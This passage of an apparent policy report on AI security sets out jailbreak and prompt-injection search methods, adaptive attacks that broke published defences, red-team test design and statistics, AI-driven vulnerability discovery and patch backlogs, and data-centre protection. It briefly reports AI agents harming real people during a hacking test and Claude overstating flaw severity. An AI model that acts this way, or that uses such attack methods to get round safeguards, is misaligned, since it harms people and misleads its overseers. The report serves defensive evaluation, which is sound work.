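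Jailbreaks are the language-model counterpart. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so they search for a wording that the model doesn't refuse. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes three ways to search. Attackers can write prompts by hand, often as role-play. If they have access to the model's internals, they can use a program to find a string of characters that looks like nonsense but makes a refusal unlikely. They can also have a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt. This last method requires only an ordinary account and produces normal-looking text.

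### Defences against evasion, and a narrow guarantee

For years, researchers published defences for image models that others soon broke. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding a rounding step, so the formula above no longer gave the attacker a direction. The model's mistakes remained, and the researchers found them by replacing such steps with smooth approximations and following those gradients instead. They broke six defences completely and the seventh partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others broke 13 more, even though the developers had tried to test against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attack around it.

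Adversarial training has lasted better. In this method, the developer searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and trains the model on the altered version. This protects only against the kinds of change the developer searched for.

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In randomised smoothing, a common method, the computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the top answer wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than

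R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and others used this method to certify correct answers for 49% of photographs in a standard test against any change smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a typical photograph shifts each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The guarantee doesn't cover a sticker 20 pixels square that shifts every colour value by half its range, because that change has a size of about 17. For text, certificates cover only limited edits, such as a few added words, so they don't cover a jailbreak that rewords the whole request.

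### Twelve language-model defences

Developers of language-model defences often tested them on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. Their programs generated hostile texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but in these tests most of the 12 failed over 90% of the time. The table shows five of the defences.

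| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and flags any tool call that appears both times | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

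The first two defences had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. MELON failed because the attackers found texts that triggered the harmful action only in the real run. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded on every test.

These figures apply to a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power, and didn't try to measure how little would be enough to break each defence. When attacking the filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. They still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

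Other researchers had already broken Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler broke both released models in every case by making three changes to the attack the defence's developers had used.

### Commercial safeguards in 2026

Leading developers now combine refusal training with several filters and monitors. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four products defended this way. The researchers divided known jailbreak techniques into 67 parts and combined these into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. They tried the attacks on requests about hacking, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these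 areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest capable model.

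The two zeros are consistent with Nasr and colleagues' findings, because Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and left out those that adapt to the target, which would have cost too much to run at this scale. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an adaptive attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Layered safeguards therefore seem to stop cheap attacks well, but a skilled attacker with time and money can still get through.

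### Running a test

The insurer can test its claims assistant in six steps.

1. Write down what the attacker can see and spend. A claimant sees only the insurer's replies, but a fraud ring could rent the same model and practise on it. A reasonable budget might be 40 hours of a skilled tester's time and $2,000 of computing.
2. Give the testers the full design and let them revise their attacks after every reply until the budget runs out.
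3. Run ordinary letters through the same version of the system, and count how many it blocks or handles wrongly.
4. Keep a secret set of attacks that the people tuning the defence never see. If the defence does much worse on these than on the attacks it was tuned against, it has learned the old attacks and little else.
5. Have a person check a sample of the results, including apparent failures.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, system prompt, filters or tools change.

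The third step matters because a system that refuses everything will pass any test that measures only safety. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Those three may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help show which explanation is right. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

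Automated judges also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues checked theirs against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. With those error rates, a jailbreak that worked 75% of the time would appear to work about 58% of the time and miss the threshold, so their counts are probably too low. Maple and colleagues' judges, by contrast, tended to label safe replies as unsafe.

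An update can fix one weakness and expose another. Ten of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas, and it had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3 in the random test.

Testers should also record how much each way of breaking the defence would help an attacker. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks like the one for software flaws. The scale rates jailbreaks by what abilities they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

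### What zero successes can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to break a defence and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A defence that fails 1% of the time would still pass this test about one time in 20. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

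The table applies this limit to a public chatbot that receives 10,000 hostile inputs a day and to the insurer, which receives 10.

| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Chatbot: successes a day | Insurer: one success every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 days |

For the insurer, 3,000 failed attacks might be enough evidence if a successful one could cost at most £2,000. The chatbot's operator would need far more evidence if one success could help someone make a weapon.

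The attempts must also differ from each other. If the 300 attempts are 30 tricks in ten versions each, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit rises to 9.5%. Even a correct limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

By the same calculation, FAR.AI's result of no successes in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. The 67 parts can make over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 or more universal jailbreaks could exist for Claude Fable 5 even though the test found none.

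### Who can test what

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red team (staff who attack their own system) | Faults before release, using full knowledge of the design | Attacks the team didn't think of, and results the company doesn't publish |
| Bounty | That a particular attack works | Attacks that people keep, sell or never look for |
| Public competition | How many models hold up against many people under the same rules | Attacks that need rare expertise or more time |
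| Certified guarantee | That no change below a stated size alters the answer | Larger changes, including most rewording |
| Government institute | How a system holds up against specialists with no product to sell, sometimes before release | Systems whose developers refuse access |

A bug bounty in which nobody breaks a defence is weak evidence that the defence is safe. In a programme that Anthropic described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking its prototype filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public, and someone found a universal jailbreak in about a week.

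Competitions provide much more data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counted 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people in a November 2026 contest. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for the strongest model to 11.4% for the weakest. Only 1,179 of the participants had any success, so a company that hires a few testers without checking their record could easily get a falsely reassuring result. Prizes help to attract skilled testers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a $300,000 prize fund for attacks on leading companies' models.

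The insurer could start with its own staff and a hired specialist. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon should use every applicable method in the table.

### The British and American institutes

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, set out two years of results from its testing of leading models, which began in November 2023. Computer Weekly reported that AISI could still bypass every system it had tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours rather than minutes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month, Davies said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. Differences in general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a more capable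 model is harder to misuse.

AISI reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse during joint tests with the companies. In October 2026, it published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but further fine-tuning could undo it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published less about safeguards. Its clearest result came in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models it tested. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and five leading US developers had agreed to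 voluntary pre-release testing. NIST has since listed evaluations of several Chinese models, including a joint study with AISI that measured Kimi K3's hacking ability rather than whether its safeguards hold.

### Making testing capacity permanent

Skilled testers are scarce, and better safeguards take up more of their time. The time needed per jailbreak rose 42-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Another rise of that size would bring it to 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks for one person. Tests involving weapons also need specialists in biology or chemistry who can judge whether an answer is dangerous.

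Secure test sites are scarce too. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. A second secure site, run separately, would let urgent tests continue during such a pause.

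Outside researchers could do more of this testing if companies made it easier to report the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that people who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. A developer can fix this cheaply by publishing a contact address, promising not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules, and setting a deadline for its reply.

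Testers also lack a common format for results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report false positives alongside robustness, and report results separately for each way they offer a model, since the safeguards may differ. If companies used a common format, an institute could check their results and have its own testers focus on the gaps.

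A permanent testing service would need access to models that doesn't depend on each developer's consent, and funding for several years at a time so that specialists could make careers in it. Governments can begin by requiring their agencies to buy only models that have a recent independent test, which would give testers steady work and developers a reason to grant them access. CAISI already has an agreement to support evaluations for federal procurement.

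## Fixing software flaws as fast as AI finds them

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, their success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Attackers can use such models too, so an organisation's safety depends on how quickly maintainers fix flaws and users install the fixes.

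### One flaw from discovery to installation

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and manufacturers build it into phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described how the project handled a serious flaw in autumn 2026.

1. **Discovery.** Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner, the company's AI scanning service. curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. A malicious server receiving an upload could put its own data there and run code on the sender's computer.
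2. **Checking.** Someone has to reproduce a suspected flaw and judge how much harm it could do. Tong supplied a working demonstration, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.
3. **Private report.** Tong told the team on 15 September, before the flaw was public. In coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, usually 90 days.
4. **CVE number.** The project assigned the identifier CVE-2026-92392, so that everyone could refer to the same flaw by the same name.
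5. **Patch.** The team wrote a fix, brought its next release forward by two weeks and published it on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 lesser flaws.
6. **Installation.** Perhaps thirty billion copies of curl exist. Many are inside other products, whose makers have to send out their own updates, and some equipment can't be updated at all.

The first five steps took 29 days, which is fast. The flaw was serious, the report was excellent, and curl has a full-time lead developer. Most flaws take much longer to get through at least one step.

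### Project Glasswing's figures

The best public record of these waits comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so they could find flaws in their own software first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Outsiders can't check most of these, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it.

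Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The table shows its figures as of 22 May for serious flaws (those rated high or critical).

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | – |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
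| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | 69% |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 | Not comparable |
| Patched | 75 | 14% |

The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked, at maintainers' request, and that only the model had rated as serious, so the 530 are not a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. In May, the longest queue was for checking, with about 4,450 suspected serious flaws. Another 827 had passed a check but Anthropic hadn't yet reported them, and about 455 were with maintainers.

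The next table compares flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
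| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Maintainers also now do much of the checking, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to them without an independent check.

### Why so few patches?

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

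The first reason has since become much weaker. All 1,596 reports made by 22 May were more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from those reports, 967 of the reported flaws still had no known patch in November. Some were probably duplicates or false alarms that needed no patch, but a lack of time can't explain the rest.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September. It also counts 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,650 duplicates. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic.

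VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch. Anthropic's total was 421 in September, so maintainers patched about 208 flaws in the two months in which VulnCheck counted 15 fixes.

VulnCheck has stronger evidence for doubting how useful the findings are. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of checked findings were real, but outside firms had checked only 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude exaggerates severity as well. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a VulnCheck researcher, compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical,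 while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The security writer Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details, and he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, and its ledger lists a hash of each finding instead. Once a finding is revealed, readers can use the hash to check that it wasn't changed, but they can't use it to tell whether the finding was real. Schneier's objection therefore still applies to every flaw that Anthropic hasn't yet revealed.

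Whichever count is right, reports are arriving much faster than patches. Organisations do better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own software, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations have staff who know the code and permission to change it. Careful checking may also help. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI-based search that tests every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. However, the publisher is describing its own service, and working with 15 projects is much easier than working with 680.

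### What the reports cost a small team

In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours. For each report, he had to verify the claim, write a patch, find when the fault first appeared, and write a public notice.

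These reports were better than the ones curl used to get. In October 2025, Stenberg finished reviewing 809 suspected problems from two AI tools, and about 15% were real. By spring 2026, most reports were detailed and well argued, so invalid ones took longer to reject. The first Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, Stenberg's team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

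Later reports followed a similar pattern. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November. Of the 34 that Stenberg discussed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine had yet to be assessed. The team had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports it had assessed. Anthropic's 94.2% covers findings that outside firms had checked first, so these results don't contradict it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that enrolled projects receive reports without human review, and recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports.

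OSS Scanner also found the serious September flaw. If each of the 19 rejected reports took a full day, together they took the project about four working weeks, which is little compared with the benefit of fixing such a flaw in billions of devices. But curl's developers did that work, and most of the benefit went to companies that pay them nothing.

The project has had to limit its workload. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October, it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fixed version is released, but Stenberg accepts that risk because the flaws are minor.

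People who report flaws can save maintainers a lot of work. Stenberg asks for a short introduction written by a person, a script that triggers the flaw, the affected versions and, if possible, a patch. He also suggests asking maintainers how they want to receive a large batch of reports.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Three recent counts give very different answers.

| Source | Flaws counted | Time from publication to exploitation |
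|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in July–September 2026 | 3 days on average; 71% within a week |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws first known to be exploited in January–June 2026 | 23% on or before the day of publication; median of 80 days to reach its list of exploited flaws |
| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in the US government's list of exploited flaws | Median of 272 days; 23% within a week; 47% after more than a year |

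The first row comes from *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The second combines VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The third comes from *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026).

The counts differ mainly in which flaws they include. Rapid7's covers a small group of serious, recent cases. Heaton's covers the whole government list, which opened in November 2021 with many flaws that were already old. It also measures the time until officials added each flaw to the list, not until the first attack. It therefore makes attackers look slower than they are. VulnCheck's median has the same weakness, but it has fallen from 120 days to 80. A company needs to patch a few new flaws within days and also fix the old ones that attackers still use.

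Most organisations are far slower than this. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in data on 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old. That range overstates how slowly firms patch, because flaws fixed within a week are usually gone before anyone counts them.

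The number of exploited flaws has not yet grown as fast as the number of newly found ones. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, up from 432 in the first half of 2025, but their share of all new CVEs fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, or 1.3%, so AI-found flaws seem no more dangerous than others. Many of them are recent, however, and attackers may still exploit them.

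AI also weakens the secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on. Open-source maintainers often have to publish the code for a fix before users can install it, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working attacks. The danger is greatest when a project fixes its development version but not the version people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses how easy these gaps have become to find.

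### Flaws in AI-written code

AI is also adding flaws to software. In July 2025, the security company Veracode published a test of more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks. Each task could be completed in a safe or an unsafe way, and the models' code was unsafe 45% of the time. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no safer.

In December 2025, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* by Zhao and colleagues tested coding agents on more realistic tasks, using 200 feature requests from open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. About five in six of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

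Veracode chose tasks with a known security pitfall, and Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had originally built with a vulnerability, so neither figure measures the flaw rate of everyday AI-written code. Models have also improved since. Even so, both studies show that code can pass functional tests and still be unsafe, so a company that uses coding agents should give them security tests to pass as well. If agents double the amount of code a company writes, halving the flaws per line only keeps the total number of flaws the same.

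### The numbering system and its backlog

The CVE programme gives each publicly known flaw a unique number. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme with money from CISA, the US cyber defence agency. Several hundred software makers and other organisations assign the numbers. In April 2025, MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it.

The programme now has to number far more flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs in 2026 by 9 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Its figures for exploited flaws imply that roughly 35,000 of those 93,450 came in the first half of 2026, so the daily rate has more than doubled since then.

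A CVE number alone is of little use to a company with thousands of programs. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products in a form that software can read. In February 2024, NIST cut back this work, and a backlog built up. In April 2026, it stopped trying to analyse every flaw and now prioritises those that attackers are known to use and those in software that matters most to the US government. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but an insurer whose scanner relies on the database may see no warning about a flaw in a minor program, so it should check that the scanner also uses other sources.

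In September 2025, CISA set out a plan to shift the CVE programme's focus from growth to quality, with better records, more automation and more varied funding. Better records would help, but disputes over what counts as a vulnerability also take time. In February 2026, someone demanded a CVE for a curl bug that could be triggered only by an address no normal website can have. MITRE asked the project much the same question three times and took until 24 June to agree that the bug was not a vulnerability. Stenberg resists such requests partly because every curl CVE makes security teams worldwide check and update their systems.

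Many flaws in AI systems get no CVE. A CVE record normally names a product, the affected versions and a fault that can be fixed. EchoLeak got one because it was a flaw in a specific Microsoft product. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, stop working after an unannounced update, and then work again when reworded. A backdoor from poisoned data may affect every model trained on the same pages. A company that tracks only CVEs will miss these problems, so it should also ask its AI suppliers how they will announce such flaws.

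Other schemes have since been added, including Gold Eagle, which dates from July 2026, and the private schemes Akrites and Athena. Such schemes will help only if they add people who can check reports and release patches, because forwarding reports faster would just lengthen the maintainers' queue.

### Lasting remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier updates | Attackers often use flaws that have been public for over a year | Low where a product can already update itself | One bad update can stop many machines |
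| Paid maintainers | Organisations with paid staff fix their own code much faster | Perhaps $200,000 per person a year | Few people know each project well |
| Automatic patches with tests | AI systems patched 43 of 70 planted flaws in a 2025 contest | About $150 per task, plus human review | A patch can pass its tests and still be incomplete |
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | Moderate for new code, very high for rewriting old code | They don't prevent faulty logic |
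| Machine-checked proofs | The seL4 operating system kernel has a proof that its code meets its specification | About 20 person-years for 8,700 lines | They cover only what the specification states |

Updates offer the quickest gain because they deliver fixes that already exist. They can also do damage, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppliers can limit this risk by sending an update to 1% of machines first and waiting a few hours before sending it to the rest. Customers need suppliers' help because the number of patches is rising. Microsoft's monthly release fixed 118 flaws in May 2026 (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday May 2026*) and 570 in July (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*).

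Paying maintainers is the most direct way to reduce the backlog in Glasswing's figures. If each of the 4,458 reports without a known patch took a maintainer one day, the work would take about 20 person-years, or $4 million. The industry can easily afford that, but the reports are spread over hundreds of projects, and a newly hired programmer can't safely change an unfamiliar cryptography library in a day. Funding therefore has to start before an emergency and continue after it, as OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues after recent flaws in the web language PHP.

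Much of the new support comes as credits rather than cash. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has put $35 million into a fund for open-source security, after $4 million in donations. The $35 million is in credits for using Claude. TNW (2026) lists the fund's purposes as patching, automation and safer designs. Credits can help with all of these, but maintainers can't use them for living expenses.

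Automatic patching could make those credits worth more. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the contest in the table, and its organisers planted the flaws in real open-source programs. A safe procedure starts with a test that triggers the flaw. The model writes a patch, and software checks that the test no longer triggers the flaw and that the program's other tests still pass. The model then looks for the same mistake elsewhere, and a person who knows the code reviews the result. Stenberg finds that AI-written patches are usually not completely right. He also notices that whenever curl publishes a fix, researchers immediately use AI to look for anything it missed, so maintainers should run that search themselves before a release.

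Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent mistakes like curl's September flaw. About two-thirds of the CVEs on Anthropic's public list in November were memory errors, though the list may overstate their share of all flaws because Anthropic scanned many C programs, where such errors are common. Google achieved the Android result mainly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Stenberg refuses to rewrite curl because a rewrite would take years, introduce new faults and drop support for some systems. Android's experience suggests that he doesn't have to, and that projects get most of the benefit by choosing a safe language for new components.

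Proofs give the strongest assurance but take the most work. At seL4's rate, proving curl's 176,000 lines correct would take about 400 person-years. AI should reduce that work, but people would still have to specify exactly what curl is supposed to do. For now, proofs make sense for small parts that everything else depends on, such as encryption code or the software that separates one customer's data from another's.

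A government with a limited budget should first pay for maintainers of widely used projects and for tools that help them test and release patches. It can encourage safer programming languages at little cost by asking for them in new software it buys.

### Counting flaws closed on users' machines

The number of flaws found measures how hard people are looking. The number patched is a better measure of safety, but Anthropic notes that a published patch may not be widely installed, and users are safer only once they are running the fixed version.

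Suppose the insurer has 1,000 computers with a flaw that attackers start using three days after its publication. If the insurer patches half of the remaining computers every h days, the share still open after t days is 2^(−t/h). The total exposure from day 3 onwards, in computer-days, is

1,000 × 2^(−3/h) × h / ln 2.

| Time to patch half the computers | Still open on day 3 | Days until 90% are patched | Exposure in computer-days |
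|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 98% | 289 | 122,500 |
| 30 days | 93% | 100 | 40,400 |
| 7 days | 74% | 23 | 7,500 |

Going from 87 days to 7 cuts exposure by about 94%. Even the fastest insurer in the table has 740 vulnerable computers when the attacks begin, so for the most dangerous flaws it should switch off the affected feature or block access to it until the patch is installed.

The insurer can't treat every flaw this way and doesn't need to. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attackers concentrate on a small share of CVEs, and recommended ranking flaws by likelihood of attack, exposure to outsiders and possible damage. Of Rapid7's 43 flaws, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user. The insurer should fix a flaw like that first if it is on a machine exposed to the internet. CISA's current directive to US agencies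 calls for patching within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases.

For each serious flaw, the insurer should record when the fix became available and what share of its machines had it after 3, 7 and 30 days. Machines that don't respond to the scan should count as unfixed, because they may be forgotten machines, which often haven't been updated. Once a month, someone should pick a flaw marked as fixed and check which version is running on a sample of machines. Even fully updated machines may still be vulnerable if the software maker corrected only its development version.

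Anthropic could apply the same test to Glasswing. It could choose 50 of the 629 patched flaws at random, then use internet scans and download records to estimate how many copies of the affected software still lack the fix.

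## Building data centres that can resist a state attacker

Fast patching does little against the most capable states, which know of many flaws that nobody else has found. They can also tamper with chips on their way to the customer, recruit employees, or pick up the radio signals that computers give off. A developer that wants to keep its model weights from these states needs a site that meets SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. Buildings and chips take years to make, so the developer has to start long before it has a model that needs them.

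### What sets an AI data centre apart

In an ordinary data centre, most of the traffic the owner worries about enters or leaves the building, and firewalls can inspect it at the edge of the network. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work as one machine, so the owner packs AI accelerators (mostly GPUs) closely into racks, with very fast links between the chips in each rack and another fast network between racks. According to VentureBeat, the links in one rack can carry a total of 130 terabytes per second with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 260 with the newer Rubin chips. At the Blackwell rate, a two-terabyte model could move between chips in about 15 milliseconds.

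*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that these networks have no points where ordinary security tools could inspect the traffic. An intruder who gets onto one can therefore move around with little risk of encountering a filter.

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Anyone who steals a checkpoint can run the model. FAI found that existing standards include too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, and advises owners to guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most sensitive systems.

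Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. It works below the operating system and has its own network. An intruder who controls it can replace the firmware (the software that starts the server), and the new firmware will remain even if administrators reinstall the operating system or replace the disk. One stolen administrator login could give an intruder lasting control of thousands of servers.

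### NIST's four zones

In July 2026, NIST published SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft on securing the computing environment of AI data centres. It starts from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and uses the same four zones.

| Zone | What happens there | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators train and run models | Weights in memory, or the power to alter results |
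| Data storage | Training data and checkpoints | A copy of the model, or a chance to poison the next one |
| Access | A gateway receives users' requests, and other servers move data in and out | A way in, or answers for distillation |
| Management | Administrators configure and monitor everything else | Control of every server |

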